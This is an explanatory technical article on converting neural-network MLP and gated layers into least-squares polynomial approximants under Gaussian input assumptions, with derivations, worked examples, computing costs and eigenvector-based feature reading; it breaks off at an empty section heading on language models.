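# Converting MLP layers into polynomials in closed form for interpretability (polyapprox)

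## What the method does and what it assumes

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. The network stores what it has learned as large arrays of numbers, called weights, which people can rarely understand directly. Polynomial approximation replaces one layer of the network with a linear or quadratic function that computes nearly the same thing and has coefficients a person can inspect.

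In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (February 2025), Belrose and Rigg, of the research group EleutherAI, derived formulas for the polynomial that best approximates an MLP layer. The user supplies a trained layer's weights and an assumed distribution for its inputs, in the simplest case just a mean and a covariance. The formulas then give the polynomial's coefficients directly, without running data through the layer or training anything again. Belrose and Rigg released polyapprox, a code library that does the calculation, with the paper.

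### Three kinds of layer

An MLP layer (the letters stand for multilayer perceptron) takes a vector of numbers x and computes

f(x) = W₂ φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂.

The matrix W₁ and the vector b₁ turn the input into one number for each hidden unit, called its pre-activation. The function φ acts on each pre-activation separately, and W₂ and b₂ combine the results into the outputs. φ is often ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. GELU is a smooth function of similar shape.

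Many recent language models use a gated linear unit, or GLU, in the place where older ones had an MLP layer:

GLU(x) = φ(Wx + b) ⊙ (Vx + c),

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element. Leaving φ out gives the bilinear layer, (Wx + b) ⊙ (Vx + c), which performs about as well as the GLUs in common use.

The function φ makes the weights of an MLP layer hard to interpret. Without it, the layer would multiply its input by a single matrix, W₂W₁, and add a constant. The entry in row i and column j of that matrix would give the effect of input j on output i, regardless of the other inputs. With ReLU, a hidden unit contributes only when its pre-activation is positive, which depends on all the inputs. The layer therefore acts as a different matrix for each set of active units, and a layer with 100 hidden units could have as many as 2¹⁰⁰ such sets.

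A bilinear layer is nonlinear, but each of its outputs has the form (w·x + b)(v·x + c), which multiplies out into a coefficient for each product of two inputs, a coefficient for each single input, and a constant. These coefficients are the same whatever the value of x. Belrose and Rigg want coefficients of the same kind for ordinary MLP layers and GLUs, accepting some error, so that they can put the quadratic ones into a symmetric matrix and use its eigenvectors as candidate features.

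### What "best" means

The approximant, g, is a least-squares fit to the layer, f. It is the polynomial of the chosen degree with the smallest mean squared error, E‖f(x) − g(x)‖², where E is the average over the assumed inputs. Dividing this error by the variance of the layer's output, E‖f(x) − E[f(x)]‖², gives the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), and R² is one minus the FVU. R² is 1 for a perfect copy of the layer and 0 for an approximant that always returns the average output.

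Suppose the layer is a single ReLU and its input takes the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 equally often. The best line is 0.6 + 0.5x, and the best quadratic is roughly 0.17 + 0.5x + 0.21x².

| Input x | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Best line | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Best quadratic | 0.03 | −0.11 | 0.17 | 0.89 | 2.03 |

The ReLU outputs have a variance of 0.64. The line's mean squared error is 0.14, so its FVU is 0.14/0.64, or 22%, and its R² is 0.78. The quadratic reduces the error to about 0.011 and raises R² to 0.98. These scores depend on the inputs as much as on ReLU. If the input took only positive values, the best line would be x itself and R² would be exactly 1. Fitting a polynomial to a layer therefore requires first choosing which inputs to average over, and that choice is the method's main assumption.

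### Features of the model or of the data

The individual hidden units, or neurons, in an MLP layer are hard to interpret because they tend to be polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated contexts. The usual explanation is that a network uses overlapping directions to represent more concepts than it has dimensions.

The standard remedy is the sparse autoencoder, a separate and much wider network that researchers train to reproduce the original network's activations with only a few of its own units active at a time. Each unit then stands for one direction in the original network, and ideally one concept.

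Belrose and Rigg object that it is unclear how much such features reflect the model and how much they reflect the data. Several experiments support this concern. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models of 70 million to about 7 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. Another language model wrote an explanation of each feature and was scored on how well it could use the explanation to pick out text that activated the feature. In many settings, the scores for the random models came close to those for the trained ones, even though the random models had learned nothing. However, features in the trained models depended less on single words or word pieces in later layers, a trend absent from the random models.

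The features a sparse autoencoder learns also depend on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random initialization. Two autoencoders with 131,000 features each, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, fixed parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. In a separate test on artificial data with 3,200 known features, the autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance, yet three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the features.

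Most of this evidence counts against the scores that researchers use to judge sparse autoencoders. It does not prove that the autoencoders learn nothing about the model, and Heap and colleagues say that some features do come from learned computation. It also does not automatically favour polynomials, because R² is the same ratio as the explained variance in the artificial test, where a respectable value went together with mostly wrong features. The polynomial method does avoid the dependence on chance, because a least-squares problem has a single solution as long as no polynomial term is redundant. Two users with the same weights and the same assumptions therefore get the same coefficients.

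### The argument for Gaussian inputs

Averaging over the training data would let regularities in the dataset shape the coefficients, a problem Belrose and Rigg suspect sparse autoencoders have. They want features of the model itself, so they start from the premise that the assumed distribution should contain as little information about the data as possible.

Fitting the polynomial requires knowing at least where the inputs lie and how widely they spread, so Belrose and Rigg use only the inputs' mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. Stopping there is partly a convenience, but if one also fixes a nonzero skewness (a measure of lopsidedness), no distribution on the whole number line attains the highest possible entropy, and the rest of the argument requires one that does.

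Entropy measures how unpredictable a distribution is. For a probability density p, it equals −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx. The argument's next premise is the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the distribution with the highest entropy among all those that fit the known constraints, since any other would build in some regularity that the constraints do not require. This principle is a rule of method, not a theorem. For continuous quantities, the result also depends on the scale of measurement. Someone who recorded the inputs as logarithms and fixed the mean and variance of those logarithms would get a different distribution.

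Maximising entropy with a fixed mean μ and covariance Σ gives a density proportional to the exponential of a quadratic function of x. The only such density with that mean and covariance is the Gaussian N(μ, Σ), so the method fits the polynomial assuming that inputs are drawn from N(μ, Σ).

Apart from the entropy argument, assuming Gaussian inputs simplifies the calculation. Linear maps turn Gaussian vectors into Gaussian vectors, so the pre-activations are Gaussian too, and the averages in the least-squares problem reduce to integrals over one variable. Belrose and Rigg also allow a mixture of several Gaussians, such as one for each class of image.

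Earlier research provides some empirical support for the Gaussian assumption, but also a reason for caution. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) found that networks early in training do well on maximum-entropy data that share only the low-order statistics of the real data, such as mean and covariance. The networks lost this ability later in training, so a fully trained network may well respond to structure that a Gaussian does not contain.

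### When real inputs are not Gaussian

A polynomial fitted on Gaussian inputs may not match the layer on other inputs. The quadratic in the ReLU example is excellent between −2 and 2, but at x = 4 it gives 5.6 instead of 4, and at x = 10 it gives 26.6 instead of 10. The risk is greater with hundreds of inputs, because real data may fill only a thin region of the space, where samples from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance almost never fall. The polynomial could then fit well only where there are no real inputs, and a high R² on Gaussian samples would not reveal this. Belrose and Rigg measured R² on samples from a Gaussian mixture that imitates MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. This was a favourable case, because people find it hard to tell samples from such a mixture from real digits.

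Evidence that MLP inputs in language models are Gaussian is mixed. *Expected Attention* (2025), a paper on reducing language models' memory use, finds that the values entering MLP layers in Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1-8B and Gemma 3-12B mostly have single-peaked, roughly Gaussian distributions, apart from a few extreme outliers. *DartQuant* (2025), a paper on storing models at lower numerical precision, describes activations with much heavier tails than a Gaussian, closer to a Laplace distribution. The papers may disagree partly because activations differ across the model, since *Expected Attention* also cites a finding that values inside a layer are more Laplace-like than those entering it. The polynomial method's assumption concerns the entering values, where a Gaussian appears to fit better. However, histograms of individual values cannot show whether the whole input vector is jointly Gaussian.

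A more direct test comes from *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, in which Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) studied why many sparse autoencoder features never become active. They covered 454 combinations of model and layer, from language, vision, protein and genomic models. They treated weighted sums of a layer's activations as Gaussian, just as Belrose and Rigg treat pre-activations, and calculated how many features would be permanently inactive before training began. The theory ordered the layers well, with a rank correlation of 0.82 between predictor and outcome, but it predicted too many inactive features on some layers. Real activations sometimes reached well past the roughly 4.26 standard deviations expected for the largest of 100,000 Gaussian draws.

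Simon and colleagues also found layers in which a few coordinates have huge, almost constant values. These don't undermine the Gaussian assumption, because the Gaussian's mean can account for them. Heavy tails are a problem, because a quadratic is least accurate on extreme inputs. The test also used random weights, and random weighted sums of many numbers tend to be roughly Gaussian, so the pre-activations of trained units could be less Gaussian than those in the test.

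Belrose and Rigg concede that the assumption will not suit every application, but argue that it is useful in itself because it keeps the approximant from overfitting to the peculiarities of one dataset. This is a fair defence for someone studying what the layer computes in general, but a weak one for someone studying what it does with English text, because they want the approximant to reflect the peculiarities of text.

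For such cases, Belrose and Rigg recommend starting from the Gaussian solution and fine-tuning it by gradient descent on samples from the distribution of interest. This loses much of the benefit of assuming Gaussian inputs. The squared error of a polynomial is a convex function of its coefficients, so fine-tuning for long enough reaches the least-squares fit to the dataset from any starting point. Unless the user stops early, starting from the Gaussian solution does little more than save computing time.

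### The Taylor series alternative

Taylor series offer a more familiar route from a function to a polynomial, and an older method takes it. Morala, Cifuentes and colleagues (2021), in *NN2Poly*, expand each activation function around zero,

φ(u) ≈ φ(0) + φ′(0)u + φ″(0)u²/2 + …,

then substitute the formula for the pre-activation u and collect the terms. The result is a polynomial in the original inputs, which they feed into the next layer, where they repeat the procedure. NN2Poly can in this way cover a network with many hidden layers, while the formulas of Belrose and Rigg deal with one hidden layer at a time. The degree multiplies at each step, however. Third-order expansions in four hidden layers produce a polynomial of degree 81, so Morala and colleagues cap the degree, typically at two or three.

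A Taylor series is accurate near the point of expansion and may be useless further away. For tanh, an S-shaped activation function, the eighth-order series around zero is correct to four decimal places at u = 0.5, but at u = 2 it gives −3.3 instead of 0.96. To keep pre-activations in the range where the series is accurate, Morala and colleagues scale the inputs to lie between −1 and 1 and constrain the network during training so that the absolute values of the weights into each hidden unit sum to one.

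They showed the effect with two networks, each with three hidden layers, trained on data from the formula 4X₁ − 3X₂X₃ plus a little noise. The polynomial closely matched the constrained network but failed to match the unconstrained one. The constrained network also learned more slowly. The requirement is awkward for interpretability, which usually studies networks that have already been trained without such a constraint.

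Raising the degree can also make the approximation worse. On a dataset of forest types with 54 input variables, the linear and quadratic polynomials chose the same class as the network about 99.3% of the time, but the cubic did so only 95.3% of the time. Morala and colleagues explain that a higher-order series is accurate over a wider range, but its error grows faster outside that range. Raising the degree cannot worsen a least-squares fit on the distribution used to fit it, because every quadratic is also a cubic whose third-degree coefficients are zero, so the best cubic fits at least as well as the best quadratic.

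The two approaches differ most on ReLU. Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so it has no Taylor series there, and the manual for *nn2poly*, the R package that implements NN2Poly, lists only tanh, softplus, sigmoid and linear activations. A least-squares fit can handle ReLU because it uses averages rather than derivatives at a particular point. Taylor coefficients do not depend on how often each input occurs, so although NN2Poly has to keep the pre-activations within a range, it doesn't need to assume how they are distributed there.

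## How the polynomial coefficients are derived

### The linear approximant

Write the linear approximant as g(x) = Bx + a, where the matrix B contains the slopes and the vector a the constants. Ordinary least squares gives

B = Cov[f(x), x] Σ⁻¹ and a = E[f(x)] − Bμ,

where Cov[f(x), x] is the matrix of covariances between each output and each input. The user supplies μ and Σ, which leaves the average output E[f(x)] and the covariance matrix to find. For most networks one would have to estimate both from samples. Belrose and Rigg calculate them exactly for a layer with one set of hidden units and Gaussian inputs.

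Hidden unit i has the pre-activation yᵢ = wᵢ·x + bᵢ, where wᵢ is row i of W₁ and bᵢ is entry i of b₁. This is a Gaussian variable with mean mᵢ = wᵢ·μ + bᵢ and variance sᵢ² = wᵢᵀΣwᵢ. The average output is W₂E[φ(y)] + b₂, so it requires only the average of φ over a Gaussian variable in one dimension. For ReLU that average is

E[ReLU(y)] = mΦ(m/s) + s p(m/s),

where p(u) = e^(−u²/2)/√(2π) is the standard normal density and Φ(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below u. GELU multiplies y by Φ(y), and its average is

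E[GELU(y)] = mΦ(m/t) + (s²/t) p(m/t), with t = √(1 + s²).

For activation functions without such a formula, Belrose and Rigg use Gauss–Hermite quadrature, which approximates the average by a weighted sum of the function's values at a few chosen points.

The covariance between output and input requires Stein's lemma, an identity for Gaussian variables. In one dimension it reads

E[(y − m)φ(y)] = s² E[φ′(y)].

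The proof is an integration by parts. A Gaussian density q(y) has the derivative −(y − m)q(y)/s², so the left-hand side equals −s²∫φ(y)q′(y)dy. Moving the derivative from q to φ removes the minus sign and gives the right-hand side. For two jointly Gaussian variables, the lemma becomes

Cov(φ(yᵢ), xⱼ) = Cov(yᵢ, xⱼ) E[φ′(yᵢ)].

The paper prints this equation with E[φ(yᵢ)xⱼ] on the left, which is correct only if xⱼ has mean zero. Otherwise the right-hand side needs the extra term E[φ(yᵢ)]E[xⱼ].

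The average slope E[φ′(y)] again has a closed form. For ReLU it is Φ(m/s), the probability that the unit is active. (ReLU's slope is undefined at zero, but a single point does not affect the average.) For GELU it is Φ(m/t) + (m/t³)p(m/t).

Since the covariance between pre-activations and inputs is W₁Σ, the covariance between outputs and inputs is W₂ diag(E[φ′(y)]) W₁Σ, where diag(·) puts the average slopes on the diagonal of a square matrix. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ leaves

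B = W₂ diag(E[φ′(y)]) W₁.

This form of the slope, which Belrose and Rigg do not use, is easier to interpret. The layer's Jacobian at a point x, the matrix of slopes of each output with respect to each input, is W₂ diag(φ′(y)) W₁, so B is the average Jacobian over the assumed inputs. In a ReLU layer, each set of active units has its own Jacobian, and B averages these matrices, weighted by how often each set occurs. With 100 hidden units, that average depends on only 100 numbers, the probability that each unit is active, however many sets there are.

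The covariance Σ now affects B only through the means and variances of the pre-activations. The formula also works when Σ has no inverse, for instance when one pixel is blank in every image. Many choices of B then fit equally well, and the average Jacobian is one of them.

### Adding products of inputs

To fit a quadratic, Belrose and Rigg append the products xⱼxₖ to the input x, forming a longer vector z. Every quadratic function of x is a linear function of z, so the least-squares formula still applies, with Cov[z] and Cov[f(x), z] in place of the earlier matrices.

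Cov[z] involves averages of up to four inputs multiplied together. A generalisation of Isserlis's theorem expresses each of these through μ and Σ. It adds up all the ways of dividing the variables into single variables and pairs, where a single variable contributes its mean and a pair its covariance. For three inputs,

E[x₁x₂x₃] = μ₁μ₂μ₃ + μ₁Σ₂₃ + μ₂Σ₁₃ + μ₃Σ₁₂.

Cov[f(x), z] is harder, because it involves averages such as E[φ(yᵢ)xⱼxₖ], an integral over three dependent variables. Belrose and Rigg reduce it to one-dimensional integrals with what they call the master theorem. If X, Y₁, …, Yₙ are jointly Gaussian and h is a continuous function, then

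E[h(X)Y₁⋯Yₙ] = a₀E[h(X)] + a₁E[h(X)X] + … + aₙE[h(X)Xⁿ],

with coefficients aₖ that depend only on the means and covariances of the variables. In the application, X is a pre-activation, h is the activation function and the Ys are inputs.

The proof regresses each Yᵢ on X, which gives Yᵢ = αᵢ + βᵢX + εᵢ, where βᵢ = Cov(X, Yᵢ)/Var(X) and αᵢ = E[Yᵢ] − βᵢE[X]. The residual εᵢ is uncorrelated with X, and jointly Gaussian variables that are uncorrelated are independent. After multiplying out the product of the Ys, one can therefore average the residuals separately, using Isserlis's theorem and the covariances

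Cov(εᵢ, εⱼ) = Cov(Yᵢ, Yⱼ) − Cov(X, Yᵢ)Cov(X, Yⱼ)/Var(X).

Only powers of X multiplied by h(X) remain. For two Ys the result is

E[h(X)Y₁Y₂] = β₁β₂E[h(X)X²] + (α₁β₂ + α₂β₁)E[h(X)X] + (α₁α₂ + Cov(ε₁, ε₂))E[h(X)].

The published version has an error in each of these two equations. In the theorem, the printed sum stops at Xⁿ⁻¹, but the paper's proof continues to Xⁿ, and that last term is necessary. For example, if n = 1, X is standard normal, and h(X) and Y₁ both equal X, the left-hand side is E[X²] = 1, but the sum without the last term is 0. The printed formula for two Ys multiplies α₁α₂ by Cov(ε₁, ε₂) instead of adding them. If Y₁ and Y₂ are the same standard normal variable, independent of X, and h is always 1, the printed formula gives 0 instead of the correct value, 1.

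What remains is to evaluate integrals of the form E[φ(y)yᵏ]. For ReLU, substituting y = m + su and expanding the powers leads to

Iₖ = ∫ uᵏp(u)du, taken from −m/s to infinity.

The first two values are I₀ = Φ(m/s) and I₁ = p(m/s), and the rest follow from

Iₖ = (−m/s)ᵏ⁻¹ p(m/s) + (k − 1)Iₖ₋₂.

The paper omits the minus sign in front of m/s. For m = s, the printed formula gives I₂ = 1.08, which is more than the same integral over the whole line, 1. The correct value is 0.60. For GELU, Belrose and Rigg use a published table of normal integrals, which expresses the higher moments in terms of the noncentral Student's t distribution.

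### The quadratic part as an average second derivative

A single Gaussian allows a shorter route. Stein's lemma has a second-order version, which *When Both Layers Learn* (2026), a paper on the training of ReLU networks, states for standard Gaussian inputs as

E[h(x)xxᵀ] = E[∇²h(x)] + E[h(x)]I,

where ∇²h is the matrix of second derivatives and I is the identity matrix. Regression on products of inputs therefore recovers average second derivatives, in the same way that regression on single inputs recovers average slopes. For inputs from N(μ, Σ), the quadratic approximant of output k is

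gₖ(x) = E[fₖ(x)] + Bₖ·(x − μ) + (x − μ)ᵀQₖ(x − μ) − tr(QₖΣ),

Qₖ = ½ ∑ᵢ W₂[k,i] E[φ″(yᵢ)] wᵢwᵢᵀ.

Here Bₖ is row k of B, the sum runs over the hidden units, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Each hidden unit contributes the matrix wᵢwᵢᵀ, whose entries are the pairwise products of the unit's input weights. The size of this contribution depends on the unit's output weight and on how sharply φ curves, on average, over its pre-activations. The formula follows from applying Stein's lemma twice, though Belrose and Rigg do not state the result in this form.

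The formula looks like the second-order Taylor series that Morala and colleagues use, but it uses the average of φ″ instead of its value at one point. For ReLU, this average is p(m/s)/s, the probability density of the pre-activation at zero, because ReLU's slope jumps there. For GELU, the average is (p(m/t)/t)(1 + 1/t² − m²/t⁴).

Hermite polynomials are another way to reach the same result. The first four are 1, u, u² − 1 and u³ − 3u. When u is standard normal, each is orthogonal to every polynomial of lower degree, meaning their product averages to zero. A Hermite expansion writes φ(y) as a weighted sum of these polynomials in u = (y − m)/s. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, use such expansions to calculate a network's average output, and note that cutting off the expansion gives the best low-degree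 approximation in mean squared error.

That statement concerns polynomials in a single pre-activation. The approximant may use any product of the inputs, but this extra freedom does not improve the approximation. By the argument behind the master theorem, averaging a quadratic function of x with yᵢ held fixed gives a polynomial in yᵢ of degree at most two, and the discarded Hermite terms are orthogonal to that polynomial. The best quadratic for the whole layer therefore comes from replacing φ in each hidden unit with the best quadratic for that unit, without changing W₁ or W₂.

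The same coefficients appeared earlier in *Efficient Algorithms for Learning Depth-2 Neural Networks with General ReLU Activations*, where Awasthi, Tang and Vijayaraghavan (2021) wanted to recover the weights of an unknown network from examples of its inputs and outputs. For standard Gaussian inputs and weight vectors of length one, their expansion gives wᵢ the coefficient Φ(bᵢ) and wᵢwᵢᵀ the coefficient p(bᵢ), each multiplied by the unit's output weight. The factor ½ in Qₖ comes from how they scale the terms.

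One cannot tell from Qₖ alone which hidden units produced it, because a matrix can be split into a sum of terms like wᵢwᵢᵀ in many ways. To identify the separate units, Awasthi and colleagues had to use terms of degree three and above, for which the corresponding split is unique under mild conditions.

### A single ReLU unit

Take one ReLU unit whose pre-activation y has mean 0 and variance 1. Its average output is p(0) = 0.399, its average slope is 0.5 and its average second derivative is also 0.399. The best line is 0.399 + 0.5y, and the best quadratic is

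0.399 + 0.5y + ½(0.399)(y² − 1) = 0.199 + 0.5y + 0.199y².

Because the Hermite terms are uncorrelated, their variances add up. The unit's output has a variance of ½ − 1/(2π) = 0.341. The linear term accounts for 0.25 of this and the quadratic term for 1/(4π) = 0.080, so R² is 0.73 for the linear fit and 0.97 for the quadratic fit. *Learning One-hidden-layer Neural Networks with Landscape Design* (Ge, Lee and Ma, 2017) lists Hermite coefficients for ReLU that agree with these values. The degree-three coefficient is zero, so the best cubic is the same as the best quadratic.

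The fit is much worse for a unit that rarely fires. When the unit's input y has mean −2, the unit is active on 2.3% of inputs, and the best quadratic is 0.135 + 0.131y + 0.027y². At y = 1, the quadratic gives 0.29, but the unit outputs 1.

| Mean of the pre-activation | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of inputs that activate the unit | 2% | 16% | 50% | 84% | 98% |
| R² of the best line | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.995 |
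| R² of the best quadratic | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.996 |
| R² of the best cubic | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.998 |

For other variances, only the ratio m/s matters, because scaling a ReLU's input scales its output by the same factor. A unit that is almost always active is close to linear, while one that is almost always off outputs zero with occasional spikes, which low-degree polynomials approximate poorly.

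A layer could have a high R² even if its approximant misrepresents every unit that rarely fires. For example, the output of the unit at mean −2 has about a sixtieth of the variance of the output of the unit at mean 0, so it barely affects the layer's total variance if their output weights are similar. Some of the rarely firing units may be the ones a researcher most wants to understand.

A layer can also be closer to a quadratic than its individual units are. Wu and colleagues use a formula that expresses the covariance between two units' outputs as a sum over Hermite degrees, where the term of degree k is proportional to the kth power of the covariance between their pre-activations. If two pre-activations with variance 1 have a correlation of 0.3, the linear term contains a factor of 0.3, the quadratic term 0.09 and the cubic term 0.027. The variation that such units share is therefore mostly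 of low degree. When many of them contribute to an output in the same direction, this shared variation adds up and the higher-degree remainder matters less. The formula can also be used to calculate R² under a single Gaussian without sampling, by comparing the terms of degree one and two with the total.

### Gaussian mixtures

Belrose and Rigg leave open whether their derivation extends usefully beyond Gaussians and mixtures of Gaussians, but Stein's lemma itself does extend. *Learning One-hidden-layer Neural Networks under General Input Distributions* (Gao, Makkuva et al., 2018) applies it to general smooth densities by replacing x with a score function built from derivatives of the density. For a standard Gaussian, the first-order score is x and the second-order score is xxᵀ − I, so the averages involving scores are the same ones a polynomial regression needs. For non-Gaussian densities,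 the first-order score is not linear in x, so the average slopes given by the lemma are no longer the least-squares coefficients.

A mixture avoids part of this problem because each of its components is Gaussian. Let component c have share πc, mean μc and covariance Σc, and let Jc and f̄c be the layer's average Jacobian and average output within it. The law of total covariance then gives

Cov[f(x), x] = ∑c πc JcΣc + ∑c πc (f̄c − f̄)(μc − μ)ᵀ,

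where f̄ is the overall average output. The first sum covers variation within components and the second covers differences between them. The same law gives the covariance of the inputs, and ordinary least squares then gives B.

For example, suppose half the inputs to a ReLU lie very close to −1 and half very close to 3. The average slope is 0.5, because the ReLU is active half the time, but the best line passes through (−1, 0) and (3, 3) and has a slope of 0.75. With one component for each class of image, the coefficients therefore depend partly on how the layer's average output differs between classes. This uses more information about the data than the single mean and covariance that the maximum-entropy argument allows.

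### Gated linear units

Output i of a GLU is φ(yᵢ)rᵢ, where yᵢ = wᵢ·x + bᵢ as before and rᵢ = vᵢ·x + cᵢ is the second linear map. Both are Gaussian when x is, so Stein's lemma gives the average output:

E[φ(yᵢ)rᵢ] = E[φ(yᵢ)]E[rᵢ] + Cov(yᵢ, rᵢ)E[φ′(yᵢ)].

The linear approximant also needs E[φ(yᵢ)rᵢxⱼ], which is the master theorem with two Ys, and the quadratic one needs the version with three. Under a single Gaussian, averaging the second derivatives again gives the quadratic part directly:

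½{E[φ″(yᵢ)rᵢ] wᵢwᵢᵀ + E[φ′(yᵢ)](wᵢvᵢᵀ + vᵢwᵢᵀ)}.

If φ is the identity, φ′ is 1 and φ″ is 0, so the expression becomes ½(wᵢvᵢᵀ + vᵢwᵢᵀ), which gives the exact quadratic coefficients of a bilinear layer.

### Computing cost

The polyapprox library is written for NumPy and PyTorch and covers both MLP layers and GLUs. The amount of computation required depends heavily on the assumed distribution.

An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, which form 784 × 785/2 = 307,720 squares and pairwise products. With the 784 pixels themselves, z has 308,504 entries. Its covariance matrix has about 95 billion entries and takes roughly 380 gigabytes at 32-bit precision, more than an H100 graphics card can hold. The time to solve the least-squares problem grows with the cube of the length of z, and therefore with the sixth power of the number of inputs, so doubling the inputs multiplies the time by 64. With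 4,096 inputs, a common size in language models, the covariance matrix would take about 280 terabytes.

None of this is necessary for a single Gaussian. If the inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the entries of z are uncorrelated. Squares such as xⱼ² have variance 2 and all other entries have variance 1, so finding each coefficient requires one division instead of solving a large system of equations. A linear change of variables, called whitening, turns any other single Gaussian into this standard one. Ge and colleagues multiply the inputs by Σ^(−1/2) and the first-layer weights by Σ^(1/2), which leaves the network's output unchanged. A nonzero mean goes into the biases. The formula for Qₖ can also be used directly, without the change of variables. With 4,096 inputs, Qₖ takes up about 67 megabytes for each output.

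Whitening does not simplify the derivation for a mixture, because a single linear map cannot standardise several components with different means and covariances. It can make the overall covariance the identity matrix, but the products in z generally stay correlated, so the large system of equations remains. On MNIST, Belrose and Rigg found the exact quadratic solution for a mixture intractable, so they started from the standard Gaussian solution and fine-tuned it.

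They regard degree two as the practical limit, since the number of coefficients grows by a factor of roughly d with each further degree. A cubic in 784 inputs has about 80.6 million third-degree terms for each output. Under a single Gaussian, however, one can evaluate a cubic approximant without writing out its coefficients, by replacing φ with a separate cubic for each hidden unit. This takes about as much computation as running the original layer. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes, the degree-k part of a hidden unit behaves like a rank-one tensor, an array whose entries are products of k entries of wᵢ. One can therefore measure how much a third degree would improve the fit, but inspecting the interactions themselves would still require the full array or a compressed version of it.

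## Reading features from the quadratic terms: eigenvectors and bilinear layers

For each output, the quadratic part of the approximant is a symmetric matrix with an entry for every pair of input dimensions, which is too many to read one at a time even for MNIST. Eigendecomposition breaks the matrix into weighted patterns, each the size of one input vector, and a few of these may account for most of the matrix. Researchers developed this method on bilinear layers, which need no approximation.

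### The interaction matrix

In a 2023 technical note, Lee Sharkey suggested that bilinear layers are intrinsically interpretable because linear operations on a single array of numbers can express everything they compute. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, including polyapprox co-author Rigg, turned this suggestion into a method in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024).

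Without biases, hidden unit a of a bilinear layer (Wx) ⊙ (Vx) computes (wₐ·x)(vₐ·x), where wₐ and vₐ are the a-th rows of W and V. This equals xᵀ(wₐvₐᵀ)x, so the entry in row i and column j of wₐvₐᵀ multiplies xᵢxⱼ. Stacking these matrices, one per hidden unit, gives a third-order tensor with entries wₐᵢvₐⱼ.

To explain one output, such as a classifier's score for the digit 5, one adds up the matrices with the weights uₐ that connect the hidden units to that output. Since xᵢxⱼ and xⱼxᵢ are the same number, averaging the sum with its transpose changes nothing in the output. The result is the interaction matrix

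Q = ½ ∑ₐ uₐ(wₐvₐᵀ + vₐwₐᵀ).

A symmetric matrix of size d has d perpendicular eigenvectors e₁, …, e_d of length one, with real eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d. The output is therefore

xᵀQx = ∑ᵢ λᵢ(eᵢ·x)².

Each term depends on the input only through its overlap with one pattern. Keeping the terms whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value gives the best approximation to Q with that number of terms.

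### A product of two inputs

Take the function x₁x₂. Its interaction matrix has zeros on the diagonal and ½ in the other two places. The eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue ½, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue −½, which gives

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)².

For the input (3, 2), the two terms are 6.25 and −0.25, which add up to 6. For (3, 0), they are 2.25 and −2.25, which cancel. A multiplication therefore appears in the decomposition as a pair of eigenvalues with opposite signs, and the two eigenvectors have to be interpreted together.

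The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary because squaring removes it, so (1, −1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2 give the same term. The positive and negative regions in a picture of an eigenvector are therefore interchangeable. The term is large for an input that matches either region, but zero for one that matches both equally. Pearce and colleagues compare this to the logical operation XOR, which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds.

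If two eigenvalues are equal, their eigenvectors are arbitrary too. For x₁² + x₂², any two perpendicular directions can serve as the eigenvectors. The problem is milder when the eigenvalues are nearly equal, but a small change in the weights can still rotate the eigenvectors a long way.

### Eigenvectors in trained image classifiers

Pearce and colleagues trained small classifiers, each with one bilinear layer, on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. They computed an interaction matrix for each class and displayed its eigenvectors as images. Only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were large enough to matter. For the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors matched the horizontal top stroke in different positions, and the next two matched the bottom of the digit. Negative eigenvectors mostly matched evidence against the class, such as an upward curve in the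 top right where a 5 has its horizontal stroke. *Weight-based Decomposition*, an earlier paper by three of the same researchers (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), found that keeping only ten eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by less than 1%.

The images were clearer when the network was trained with regularization. Without it, the eigenvectors had large values near the edge of the image, where digits rarely have ink. Adding random noise to the inputs during training removed most of these large edge values. Pearce and colleagues also built a mask from an eigenvector of the unregularized network, restricted it to edge pixels active in fewer than 1% of images, and added it to test images. The mask caused more errors than a randomly shuffled one, so the edge patterns were a real property of that network.

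The top eigenvectors were also similar across training runs. When Pearce and colleagues retrained a classifier from a different random start, the new top eigenvector had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 with the old one, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Sparse autoencoders were much less consistent in Paulo and Belrose's experiment, even though the underlying model stayed fixed. However, a digit classifier has far fewer features than Llama 3 8B, so there are fewer that could differ between runs.

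In one experiment with a known answer, the network had to label an image "true" if it resembled either a particular picture of a 1 or its negative. The interaction matrix had a single large positive eigenvalue, and its eigenvector reproduced the target picture. This is good evidence that the method can recover what a network computes, but the task suited it unusually well, because an image's squared overlap with a pattern is the same as its squared overlap with the pattern's negative.

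### Eigenvectors in language models

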